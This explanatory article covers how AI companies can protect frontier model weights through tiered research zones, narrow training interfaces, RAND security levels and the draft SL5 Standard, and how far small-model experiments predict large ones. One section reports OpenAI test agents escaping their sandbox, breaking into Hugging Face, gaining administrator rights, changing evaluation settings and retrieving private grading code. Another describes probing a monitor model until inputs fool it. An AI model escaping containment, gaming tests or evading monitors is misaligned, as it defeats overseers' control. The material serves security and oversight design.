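# Tiered research environments and narrow interfaces to frontier model weights

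## Why research code at AI companies can reach model weights

A tiered research environment is a computing setup that an AI company divides into zones, with stricter rules on code and output in the zones that hold stronger models. Researchers outside the strictest zone work on those models through a narrow interface, a fixed set of reviewed operations that does not include reading the model itself. Companies have a reason to want this setup because their researchers need to change code many times a day, which conflicts with preventing anyone from stealing a copy of the strongest model. The ordinary way of doing AI research makes frequent code changes very easy but protects the model poorly.

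### A model with two weights

A thief would be after the model's weights, which are the numbers it has learned. For example, a toy model might predict a taxi fare by multiplying the length of the ride in kilometres by 2, then multiplying the result by 3. Its weights are 2 and 3. For a ride of one kilometre, the intermediate result is 2 and the predicted fare is 6. The intermediate result is called an activation, and it depends on the length of the ride.

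Suppose the true fare was 5. Training needs a score for the error, commonly the squared difference, which here is (6 − 5)² = 1. Calculus gives the gradient, which is how fast that score changes as each weight changes. It is 6 for the first weight and 4 for the second. Both are positive, so lowering both weights lowers the error. A training program subtracts a small fraction of the gradient, say one hundredth, and the weights become 1.94 and 2.96. The predicted fare drops to about 5.74. Repeating this over many rides makes the predicted fares roughly right.

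A checkpoint is a copy of the two weights saved to disk at any point during training. Fine-tuning runs the same procedure on new examples, starting from an already trained model, for instance to adapt the fares to another city.

A large language model differs from the taxi model in scale and structure. Its input is text cut into tokens (words or parts of words), its activations are long lists of numbers at each of many layers, and its output is a probability for every possible next token. The weights of a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability of its time, fill terabytes. Whoever has the weights of either model can run it on any input and retrain it at will, without help from the company that paid for the training. In the taxi model, those weights are the 2 and the 3, whereas a customer who can only ask for a fare sees just the output, 6.

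*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, is built on this asymmetry. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Anyone reproducing the weights would have to pay again for the data, computing power and algorithmic know-how, while a thief would need only computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the arrangement of layers that the weights fit into, which the thief might work out from the structure of the weights. By RAND's count, the weights of at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had already leaked permanently; it cites a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024.

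Weights are also easier to guard than a company's other secrets. Many engineers have to know a model's architecture to do their jobs, and any of them could leak it from memory. The weights are terabytes of data, which is too much for anyone to memorise.

### The default workflow

A researcher who wants to fine-tune a model normally writes a script, usually in Python, and runs it on a shared machine that has the right processors and can open the right checkpoint. The script loads the weights into memory, runs batches of examples through the model, computes gradients, changes the weights and saves a new checkpoint. All of these steps need the weights in the script's own memory, where the script can do anything with them that a program can do with data. Security people call the ability to run arbitrary code that can read the weights "direct weight access".

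Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research, wrote in October 2025 that fine-tuning is part of the job for a large fraction of researchers at frontier developers. His "informed guess" was that 90% of those who fine-tune do it with scripts on machines that can reach the weights. The estimate appears in *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*, a Redwood Research post about a new commercial fine-tuning service.

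Shlegeris cited no survey or company records for this guess, and it is more than a year old in a fast-moving field. It also covers only fine-tuning. For sampling (getting a model to produce text), he observed that researchers were already happy to use a central server instead of running the model themselves. Still, the guess is plausible as a description of how people had learned to work. A script with the weights in its memory is the most flexible tool a researcher can have, and the fine-tuning services that existed before then mostly let users choose the data but not the training algorithm.

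Most obviously, direct access lets a researcher copy the weights. The script that saves a legitimate checkpoint can save a second one, which a dishonest researcher can then try to move out of the company. Removing weights from a company's control without authorisation is called exfiltration. Size offers some protection, since the weights may be larger than anything else the researcher handles. Shlegeris thought this protection was weak, because machine learning research routinely produces very large files and a thief can take a large file out in pieces.

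Access to the weights is a risk even if nobody steals them. A researcher who can load them can run the model privately, so the company can no longer be sure that it logs everything its most powerful system produces. Filters on the company's official service, such as those that block help with weapons, don't apply to these private runs.

A researcher who has the weights can also fine-tune the model however they like and use the altered version, again with no record. Shlegeris gives a subtler example than outright misuse. Companies increasingly use one model to watch for dangerous actions by people and by other models. An insider with a private copy of the watching model could keep testing inputs on it until they found some that fooled it, and only then act.

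He judged that for most researchers at AI companies, learning the architecture would be trivial and misusing the weights fairly easy. Stealing the weights, the attack that gets the most attention, would be the hardest of the three, but he thought it "plausibly doable" for somebody who really tried and was fairly creative about it.

### Why not review the code?

Software companies normally guard against dangerous code by having a second person read every change before it runs. This works tolerably well for a payment system, but research code that can reach model weights involves too many changes for people to review them all.

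If 200 researchers at a company each change their training code ten times a day, and each change takes fifteen minutes to review, the reviews take 500 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than sixty people. These numbers are only illustrative, but the load would be heavy under any realistic assumptions. The delay may be a bigger problem than the reviewers' time. Research code changes hourly because the results of each experiment determine what to try next, so a researcher can't submit ten changes in the morning and collect ten approvals at night. If each approval takes two hours, a researcher can try at most four changes in an eight-hour day.

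Code review would not catch much misuse of the weights. A reviewer of a payroll program can question a new line that reads the salary table, but reading the weights is not suspicious in training code, because nearly every useful line does it. Researchers write the weights to disk to save checkpoints, and a thief would start the same way. The reviewer has to tell the two apart by the file path, and may be tired from checking dozens of other changes that day.

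A company could accept slower research, or drop the review and trust its staff. A third option relies on the RAND report's observation that people use weights constantly, but most uses do not require flexible read access to the full set. If that is right, the company can review a small number of operations once, run only those next to the weights, and let researchers change all other code as often as they like. This idea is the basis for the zones and permitted interfaces of a tiered environment.

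### Security levels, and where insiders come in

How much trouble a company should take depends on whom it expects to keep out. RAND interviewed 32 people for its report, 14 of them staff of frontier AI companies, and drew up five security levels that have since become common shorthand. Each names the attackers that a company at that level could probably stop:

- **SL1:** amateurs.
- **SL2:** professional hackers who put in moderate effort or take whatever target is easiest.
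- **SL3:** organised cybercrime groups, and insiders.
- **SL4:** the standard operations of the most capable state hacking organisations.
- **SL5:** the operations to which those same organisations give top priority.

SL3 is the first of RAND's security levels to cover insider threats, and the default workflow becomes hard to defend at that level. Patching software and locking down accounts keep out outsiders, which is most of what a company needs against an amateur, but they do little to stop an employee whose job involves loading the weights. RAND therefore includes copy-resistant interfaces to the weights among its SL3 measures. Insiders remain a threat at higher levels because a foreign intelligence service can bribe or threaten an employee instead of breaking in.

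RAND designed its scale to rate protection against theft, copying and imitation of the weights. The scale does not cover an employee who runs the model unlogged, or retrains it, on the company's own machines, because that employee has not stolen anything. A company could in principle earn a high level and still have two of the three problems that Shlegeris described.

### AI agents as insiders

Until recently "insider" meant a person, but a growing share of the work inside AI companies is now done by agents, AI models that carry out a task over many steps by writing code, running it and reacting to the result. The French technology outlet LeMagIT reported in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave the share of Claude's code written by Claude as 90% in its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing. OpenAI's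 *How agents are transforming work* reports that median use of the coding agent Codex in the company's research department, measured by the amount of text the agent produced, was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025.

An agent that works on training code needs much the same access as the researcher who started it. If the researcher's scripts can read the weights, so can the agent's. The agent therefore has an insider's access, and Shlegeris argued that everything he had written about human insiders also applies to misaligned agents, meaning agents that pursue something their developers did not intend. Agents also make the review problem worse, because they produce code faster than people do and far faster than people can read it. Using another model to review the code helps with the volume, but the company then relies on one AI system to check another.

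In July 2026, agents undergoing cybersecurity tests at OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI reported that August, in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, that the agents had also gained administrator rights on part of its own research infrastructure. According to a later OpenAI account, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #195* (2026), five agents ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

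According to OpenAI, these agents were trying to succeed at the tests they had been set, many of which no model had ever solved, and looked for answers wherever they could reach. Nobody had bribed them or told them to do it. A security team that screens employees for debts and grudges has no equivalent check for this kind of motive. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) called the episode a "warning shot" and listed tighter control of access to model weights among the company's responses.

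There are limits to what the case proves. OpenAI did not mention any copying of weights when it described the agents' activity on its own infrastructure, and the research cluster they took over supported the virtual machines used for testing. The agents were also running with reduced safeguards, unlike the ordinary coding assistants researchers use. Outside confirmation is limited too. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), investigators from the evaluation group METR and from Redwood Research, spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices, but they concentrated on July 7 to 13, before the worst of the activity on OpenAI's systems. The public has only OpenAI's account of July 19, the day of the administrator access.

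Companies rarely describe where they keep their checkpoints, but OpenAI's clean-up gives some indication. OpenAI received the alert that started its investigation on July 19. By July 23 it had locked down the weights of the model family chiefly responsible. It moved those checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the available copies from research locations, and began changing the encryption keys. Only a few OpenAI staff had ever used the main model involved, yet the first sweep missed a little-used checkpoint from the same family, which the company shut down on July 29.

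## How a tiered research environment is laid out

A tiered research environment keeps the strongest checkpoints in restricted storage from the start, whereas OpenAI locked its checkpoints away after its agents had taken over part of its research systems. The two most detailed public designs are an appendix to RAND's 2024 report and a draft standard from March 2026. The appendix lists the ways of using weights that a company can safely permit. The draft standard adds rules for where each kind of code may run and what may pass from one zone to another.

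### Using weights without reading them

RAND's central rule applies from SL3, the level at which a company defends against its own insiders. Under this rule, nobody can read the weights directly, including people authorised to work on them. Everyone must use a software interface, and every interface to every copy of the weights must meet at least one of three constraints.

The narrowest interface is a list of certified operations. The company's security team certifies that each operation would be difficult to abuse to extract the full weights. An operation for sampling might accept text and return only the model's next token. RAND proposes two operations for fine-tuning, open only to trusted researchers. The forward operation takes an input and returns the result of the model's final layer. The backward operation takes the gradient for that layer and returns the gradient for the input.

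The taxi-fare model, with its weights of 2 and 3, shows how a researcher can train through such a pair. She sends in a ride of one kilometre and gets back a fare of 6. On her own machine, she compares this with the true fare of 5, using any error score she likes. With squared error, the score grows at a rate of 2 per unit of fare, so she sends in a gradient of 2. Behind the interface, the system computes the gradients for the two weights (6 and 4, as before), adjusts the weights and returns the gradient for the input, which is 12. She receives only the numbers 6 and 12, neither of which is a weight.

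Certifying an operation requires checking for indirect ways to extract the weights, as well as outright copying. If a function returns the weight at a given position, a researcher can call it in a loop to get every weight. RAND also warns against letting researchers supply arbitrary scoring formulas for the system to run alongside the weights. If a formula can refer to the weights, a researcher can define the score as "the value of the first weight", and the system will return that weight.

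A company can also let researchers run any code next to the weights and restrict what comes out. RAND describes a server with one channel that only accepts code and data, and another that only returns results, slowly. The total output per year might be less than 1% of the size of the weights. Researchers can do nearly everything they could with an ordinary script, but they have to limit how much output they return.

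The most permissive arrangement is an isolated room or network. Engineers there can run any code and produce as much output as they want on machines with no outside connections, and guards make sure that no phone or storage device enters or leaves. RAND assumes that what people carry out in their heads or on paper is too little to matter. It considered this arrangement promising for the work that needs the most flexibility, but expensive and hard to scale.

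RAND noted that many existing workflows, including popular debugging and interpretability software, meet none of these constraints because they give the user full access to the weights.

### How many people get in

RAND caps the number of people who may have the riskier kinds of access. At most 100 people may run their own code under an output limit, at most 50 may use the isolated network, and at most 20 may copy the weights. Certified operations have no cap, but users must have a concrete need. Permissions expire unless someone renews them. Each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. At least two people must approve any change to the interface's code.

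A company with 200 researchers who fine-tune models could therefore let at most half of them run their own code near the weights, and the rest would have to use certified operations. The ceilings push most research towards the narrowest interface, so its quality matters a great deal.

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company cuts that number to something like the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND argued that better narrow interfaces ease this conflict considerably. That is plausible, since researchers who can do their jobs through certified operations have no reason to ask for wider access, but it assumes that those operations cover most of what researchers do.

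These rules concern large trained models. RAND's definition of the research environment excludes research on smaller models, and the report as a whole excludes models whose weights are not critical to secure. These exclusions allow a lower tier, where a researcher can still run the familiar script on a small model, with the weights in its memory and no code review.

### What stronger attackers change

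RAND's two highest levels assume a state attacker with a stock of software flaws that nobody else has discovered, so interface software alone is too weak a barrier. At SL4, all traffic between the weights and the outside goes through specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary code, such as chips configured for one fixed job. This hardware supports simple requests to run the model and, if necessary, to train it. SL4 also limits output on every connection, whereas SL3 limits it only for researchers who run their own code.

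SL4 also requires any change to the interface's code to wait at least 24 hours between proposal and approval, so that an attacker who has hijacked several employees' computers can't propose a malicious change and approve it overnight. A day's wait is a minor inconvenience for an interface that changes once a month, but it would make work on research code that changes every hour impractical. The design therefore works only if researchers can keep their own code out of the interface.

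At SL5, the weights may be kept in only two kinds of place. One is a completely isolated network, where RAND expected companies to train models and do any research that needs direct access. Apart from connections essential to production, people use this network only in person and never alone. The other is a sealed device modelled on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box in which organisations keep their most valuable encryption keys. The device would only run and fine-tune the model, and its hardware would restrict the choice of scoring formula.

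RAND knew of no such device in 2024 and left open how much flexibility one could offer. It also judged that no company could yet achieve SL5. The experts disagreed most about these levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

### The SL5 Standard's zones

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turned RAND's highest security level, SL5, into specific controls arranged in zones. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Version 0.1 is a preliminary draft and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. Its contributors include security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic, though contributing did not imply endorsement. The Institute for Security and Technology wrote in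 *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practices at frontier AI organisations fall short of SL5, so the draft describes a goal rather than any company's present arrangement.

The outer zone is the SL5 Network, which has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Researchers work in this zone, and it may extend over encrypted links to offices far from the data centre. The network contains Weight Enclaves, which hold the covered models, those the company has designated as needing this level of protection. Everything that needs direct access to a covered model's weights happens inside an enclave. Lower-risk models run elsewhere in the network.

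The zones differ most in what code may run. In a Weight Enclave, the company must approve every program. Once a program passes testing, the company signs it cryptographically, and the AI processors run only signed code. Thiergart and colleagues also prohibit interactive coding in the enclaves, so researchers cannot explore a problem as many normally do, by typing a line of code, looking at the result and deciding on the next line.

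In the outer network, researchers can run code that has not gone through full human review, provided it runs in confined machines with limited privileges. These can be separate physical computers or virtual machines. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind automated research, in which a covered model designs experiments and writes the code for them. The model runs in the enclave and its experiments run in the confined machines outside, so flawed experiment code does not run next to the weights.

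Approved code and requests enter the enclave, and results leave it. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, so the limit holds even if an attacker evades all monitoring. The draft suggests several ways to send less data out. The enclave can remove the text in which a model reasons before answering, or combine many results into a summary. A covered model can also send out only a high-level plan for less capable models in the outer network to carry out. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet decided how high the limit should be.

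Each enclave must fit within a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Larger transfers use encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this might make training one model across several sites infeasible.

This layout is more convenient for researchers than RAND's isolated network, which people mostly use in person, because they can send jobs to an enclave from a desk in another city. The building rules remove some of that convenience. Every place from which someone can reach the SL5 Network has to lie in a "Red Zone", a shielded area without wireless devices, modelled on US intelligence facilities. Only people with the highest of the draft's five clearances may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorised people have to be present at all times. Taken literally, these rules require a researcher who wants to try an idea on a small model to have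 either an escort or the clearance meant for custodians of the weights. A company that wanted work in its outer zone to be fast would probably have to loosen this requirement.

### One experiment, from a small model to a frontier checkpoint

An invented example shows how the zones would work. A company's models often apologise and change a correct answer when a user wrongly insists it is mistaken. A researcher wants to fine-tune this habit away by lowering the training score whenever the model abandons a correct answer.

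She starts in the outer network, on a confined machine with 5,000 example conversations and a small model that the company has not designated as covered. If the conversations came from outside the company, software has already screened them in a staging area for content designed to corrupt a model. Over two days, she and a coding agent try forty versions of the penalty. Nobody reviews the code and nothing crosses the enclave boundary. She can see everything, including the small model's weights, its activations and the exact line on which a script crashed. In the best version, the model gives in to 12% of wrong objections, down from 30%. She doesn't yet know whether a frontier model would respond in the same way.

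To find out, she has to turn the script into a request that the enclave will accept, which names a checkpoint, a dataset, a few settings and an approved training method. A sensible company would keep a copy of the enclave's software in the outer network, connected to a small model, so that she can test her request first. The test fails immediately because her penalty is not among the approved methods.

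If the interface includes RAND's forward and backward operations, she can calculate the penalty on her own machine without new approval. But then each of thousands of training steps would send raw model outputs across the boundary and use up the capped link's capacity. She instead submits the penalty, which is thirty lines of code, for approval to run inside the enclave. The reviewers check that the code uses only the model's predictions and the correct answers, never touches the weights, and reports a single average per step. Testing and signing take two days. After that, any colleague can use the penalty without another review.

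Two people must authorise the job itself, because this company requires that for anything that changes a covered model's weights. Under the draft standard, at least one of them has to be a custodian with the highest clearance. They look at which checkpoint the job uses and where the result will go, and don't need to read any code. The request and the 5,000 conversations then cross into the enclave, which loads the checkpoint, trains it and stores the new weights inside. Only a few numbers per training step cross back, and the researcher sees them as a curve on her screen.

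At step 300 the curve rises sharply, so something has gone wrong. With an ordinary script she would pause the run and inspect the weights and gradients directly, but here she can use only the diagnostics in the approved software. One shows the size of the gradient for each batch of examples, and a single batch stands out. She finds a garbled conversation in it, removes the conversation and resubmits the job, which delays her by a day. If the software had lacked that diagnostic, she would have had to reproduce the fault on the small model or wait for someone to write, test and sign a new tool.

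Finally, she tests the fine-tuned model on 2,000 questions, following each answer with a wrong objection. The enclave could score the replies itself and send out only a percentage, which would take a few bytes. She asks for the full replies because a percentage would not show whether the model had learned to be rude to everyone who disagrees with it. At about 300 tokens each and roughly four bytes per token, the replies come to 2.4 megabytes, far less than the terabytes the weights fill.

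During the week, people reviewed thirty lines of code and authorised one job twice, the second time after the fix. Nobody had to read the forty versions she tried on the small model. The gain depends heavily on how standard the work is. Fine-tuning with a modified score fits a small set of approved methods fairly well, but a researcher who needed a new kind of operation every day would spend most of her time waiting for approval.

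### A precedent in health records

RAND's interfaces and the SL5 Standard's zones are only designs, but medical researchers in England have worked in a similar way since the COVID-19 pandemic. OpenSAFELY, a platform built at the University of Oxford with the National Health Service, lets them analyse family doctors' records without seeing any patient's data. It covers 58 million full patient records, according to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY booklet 2024* (2024).

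*OpenSAFELY* (Nab, Schaffer and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. A researcher specifies which patients and which facts about them a study needs. The platform generates dummy data with the same structure as the real records, and the researcher develops the analysis on the dummy data, outside the secure environment. *Identifying Care Home Residents in Electronic Health Records*, an account of one project, explains that the code has to run to completion and pass the platform's tests before it goes further. OpenSAFELY then runs the code on the real records, inside the data centres of the two companies that supply the record systems. The researcher sees the resulting tables and graphs but never the records behind them. Before any result leaves the secure environment, a person checks that it reveals nothing about individual patients. The platform publishes a log of every run on real data.

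By spring 2026, analysts at 30 organisations had used OpenSAFELY on more than 200 projects, with over 100 published outputs (OpenSAFELY, 2026). People can evidently do serious research on data they are not allowed to look at, and OpenSAFELY makes this possible mainly by checking results. It is closest to RAND's option of arbitrary code under an output limit, except that a human checker replaces the rate cap.

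The pace is much slower than at an AI company, however. Request numbers in OpenSAFELY's *Logs* (2026) had reached 26,302 by 16 June 2026. If the platform numbers its requests in sequence, that is about a dozen a day since 2020, whereas 200 AI researchers who each changed their code ten times a day would make 2,000 requests daily. Dummy records also need only the right format for a researcher to find the bugs in her code, while a small model standing in for a large one is useful mainly if it behaves somewhat like the large one. A person can also check a table of death rates by age group much more easily than thousands of pages of text written by a model.

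### Deciding which models to cover

The enclave protects only the models that a company puts in it. Under the draft standard, each company sets its own capability thresholds and decides which of its models are covered. Covering a model slows research on it, so the people who work on the model have a reason to want it covered late or not at all, and a company under commercial pressure may well listen to them.

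Even a well-intentioned company has a timing problem, because nobody can test what a model can do until the model exists. RAND described the assessment of large-scale risk as a young field and suggested, as one cautious option, protecting potentially risky models by default until someone has assessed them. A company that leaves a new model unprotected until it is assessed will let researchers spread copies around the outer network and will then have to find them all, much as OpenAI did after the July 2026 break-in.

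Progress in AI makes the boundary between tiers harder to maintain. If a company covers only its newest models and moves each older one to the lower tier when a successor arrives, the older model keeps all its capabilities, so if it was dangerous before, it probably still is. If the company instead covers every model above a fixed level of capability, smaller and smaller models will qualify. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that from 2012 to 2023 the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. If that continued, a model trained two years later would need only an eighth of the computing power to reach the same level. Work that researchers now do freely on modest models would move into the enclave, where it would be subject to the same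 signing and waiting.

Smaller covered models would also weaken the boundary, because the output cap depends on the weights being far larger than anything researchers need to take out. RAND warned that rate limits might stop being tenable if much smaller models became dangerous, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that a company would then need other controls. The fixed threshold still seems better, because a cap that protects small models poorly is better than no cap. But a company that adopts it should expect its lower tier to shrink.

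### Secrets in the lower tier

Researchers in the lower tier also develop company methods that are worth stealing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper "algorithmic insights." For example, a researcher who tries forty versions of a training method on a small model learns which one works, and that result would be useful to a competitor.

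The boundary around the weights does little to protect such knowledge, since an important insight may fit into a few sentences. Participants in RAND's expert workshop said some of the most valuable insights could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, slides, messages and employees' memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights. Six of these, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder and drawing information out of employees in conversation, were not in RAND's earlier list of ways to steal weights.

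Unlike stolen weights, a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to train a model, but it can improve every model they build afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that some insights are in this respect more valuable than any single model.

They also allow a company to protect the two unequally, for instance with weights at level 4 and insights at level 2. A company would end up roughly there if it built a strong enclave but left its small-model research on an ordinary office network. This makes sense if its main fear is that criminals will misuse a finished model, since few criminals could train their own. It would not protect the insights from a rival state with large data centres, which would want both.

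Thiergart and colleagues count research and software that could help an adversary build comparable models among the assets to protect. This is one reason to cut the entire outer network off from the internet. Doing so makes it much harder to steal files remotely, but researchers can still leave with training techniques they remember.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues guard against that kind of leak mainly with compartments, which limit how much any one person knows. At level 2, teams share sensitive work informally with those who need it. Level 3 adds formal lists of who may enter each compartment, and level 4 uses encryption to separate the compartments. At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and the measures include travel restrictions and on-site living quarters.

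Compartments work against the purpose of the lower tier, which is to let researchers try things quickly and build on one another's results. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers often need to combine insights from several areas. A coding agent that can search the whole codebase may also show a user in one compartment the methods of another. Restricting the agent prevents this but slows down the tool that now writes much of the code. The experts the team consulted mostly agreed that strong protection would be costly, but disagreed about whether a company's insights are worth the disruption.

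## What can be learned on small models and early checkpoints

A tiered environment is worthwhile only if researchers can do most of their fast work in the lower tier. If they can learn little about large models from small ones, every serious experiment has to wait in the queue for the enclave.

In his Redwood Research post, Shlegeris singled out research that needs full access to some model but not to a dangerous one, by which he meant one more capable than anything available in October 2025. He thought most of the work would fit this category.

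Performance engineers, who make models train and run faster on the same chips, can usually work with an early checkpoint of the large model. A checkpoint from the first days of training has the same layers and matrix sizes as the finished model but has learned little. Multiplying two matrices takes about the same time regardless of the numbers in them, so an engineer can time most changes on the early checkpoint. A few speedups depend on what the model has learned. For example, a small model can draft several tokens for the large model to check all at once, which saves time only if the drafts are usually right. Everyone who works on an early checkpoint can still see the company's architecture.

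Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection. Shlegeris observed that research on it already mostly involves small models. He also listed work on new optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into changes to the weights. The taxi-fare example used the simplest optimiser, which subtracts a hundredth of the gradient. He was unsure about quantization, which stores weights with fewer digits, and treated interpretability as the main exception.

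He thought this work, together with what researchers could do through a fine-tuning interface, might be the majority, "perhaps the vast majority", of research and engineering at AI companies. He offered no figures. Even if a tenth of researchers still needed direct access, he argued, the company could concentrate its attention on them.

*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how data teams at frontier companies routinely train small stand-in models because a full-size run for every option would be too expensive. Researchers therefore already work this way for reasons unrelated to security. But they would have to do so even if small models were poor guides, so the practice doesn't show that results from small models carry over to large ones.

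### Predicting a large run from small ones

Researchers usually track a model's loss, its average error on text or images it has not seen. As models grow, the loss tends to fall along a smooth curve called a scaling law:

L(N) = E + A / N^α

N is the number of parameters, here meaning weights. E is the loss that remains however large the model is. A sets the size of the rest of the loss, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as N grows. Researchers train several small models, fit E, A and α to the results, and calculate the loss for a size they have not trained.

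*How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) reports a scaling law from 72 video models trained on driving footage, with between 1.6 million and 1.1 billion parameters. The fitted law for loss was L(N) = 0.0596 + 0.1042 × N^−0.2126, where N is the number of parameters in millions. For a model with 447.3 million parameters, N^−0.2126 is 0.273, so the predicted loss is 0.0596 + 0.0285 = 0.0881. The measured loss was 0.0886. Extrapolating to 9 billion parameters (N = 9,000) reduces N^−0.2126 to 0.144 and the predicted loss to 0.0596 + 0.0150 = 0.0746. That is about 15% lower than the prediction for the 447.3-million-parameter model, which is one-twentieth the size.

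Four fifths of that predicted loss is the floor, which nobody observes directly in small runs. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to several independent sets of language models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data but diverged at larger scales because the estimates of the floor varied greatly. Extrapolation worked over about one order of magnitude. Beyond that, they warn against choosing a method just because it has the lowest predicted loss.

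Other forecasts have been more accurate over larger increases in scale. The Marin team, which develops open models, published a forecast for its largest Delphi model before training it. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the forecast for this 25-billion-parameter model came within 0.2% of the final loss and used 300 times less computing power than the run itself. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reports a similar test on the training runs from Chinchilla, an older and well-known scaling study. A scaling law fitted to models of up to 4 billion parameters missed the loss of larger ones by 1.34% on average, and a more flexible curve missed by 0.79%.

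These small errors matter because loss falls very slowly as computing power grows. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in the computing power needed. At that rate, an error of 1.34% corresponds to about 27% of the computing power for a training run, enough to hide a valuable improvement. Delphi's 0.2% error corresponds to about 4%.

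Benchmark scores are harder to forecast than loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, 2026) predicted them for training budgets up to 6.7 times larger than its small experiments used, a much shorter extrapolation than Delphi's.

Some of the distrust of small models may come from careless tuning of hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses, such as the learning rate (the fraction of the gradient that the optimiser subtracts). When Lourie and colleagues tried only 4 combinations of settings at each model size, they saw no scaling law. The law became clear with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. Small models are also more sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

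The lower tier suits this kind of search well. The same team calculated that one run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million. A researcher can launch hundreds of these small runs without anyone reviewing the code.

### Carrying the settings upward

A company can't try hundreds of learning rates on a frontier model, and the best rate for a small model is usually wrong for a large one. The standard remedy is maximal update parametrisation, or muP, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021. It adjusts settings such as the learning rate to the model's width, which is the number of activations at each layer.

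Suppose a layer adds up 100 inputs, each about 1 in size, and a training step moves every weight by 0.01 in the direction that raises the sum. The output rises by 100 × 0.01 = 1. In a layer with 1,000 inputs, the same step raises the output by 10, which can wreck what the model has already learned. Dividing the learning rate by ten brings the change back to 1.

*Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) gives the general rule that the learning rate for the hidden layers should be inversely proportional to the width. If 0.004 works best at width 256, a model of width 8,192 is 32 times as wide and should use 0.000125. The method also sets the size of the random starting weights. The rule is for optimisers such as Adam, the most common kind, which move each weight by a similar amount. Other optimisers need different formulas.

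*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves that, for a simplified network whose layers only multiply and add, the best learning rate under μP approaches a fixed, nonzero value as the network widens. The best rate drifts towards zero under ordinary settings, so researchers would have to search for it again at every size.

Frontier models differ from small ones in more than width. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), a learning rate found on a 12-layer image model worked well for wider models of similar depth, but a much deeper model learned poorly with it. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites findings that learning-rate transfer works mainly early in training unless researchers also adjust weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights. Extensions of muP for depth exist, but a company would be rash to trust any of them on its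 largest run without first testing it at an intermediate size.

Optimiser research shows how much depends on adjusting settings to model size. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared newer optimisers with AdamW, the usual choice. The best were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Qiu and colleagues suspected that poorly scaled settings caused this decline. When they scaled the learning rate by muP and weight decay by width, three of the new optimisers stayed about 1.4 times as fast from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With incorrect scaling, the advantage quickly vanished.

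The two teams' experiments differ in too many ways to settle the matter, and neither went far beyond a billion parameters. But at least one of the new optimisers has worked at full size. Kimi K2, an open model with about a trillion parameters, was trained with a variant of Muon.

### How often the winner stays the winner

Most research decisions don't need an exact forecast of a large model's performance. A researcher choosing between two sets of training data only needs the set that works better on the small model to also work better on the large one.

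In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how often small models rank training data in the same order as larger ones. They trained 1,050 models on 25 text collections, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and ranked the collections by how well the models answered questions from ten benchmarks. The rankings at 150 million and 1 billion parameters agreed on the order of about 80% of pairs of collections, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the eight methods they tried for fitting scaling laws across several sizes gave better decisions for the same amount of compute.

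A smaller test of fine-tuning data gave almost the same rate. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports scores for seven ways of selecting examples, on models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Of the 21 pairs of methods, 17 ranked in the same order on both models. The best method on the small model came second on the large one, with 51.90 points against 51.92 for the top method, so a researcher who chose by the small model's results would have lost only 0.02 points.

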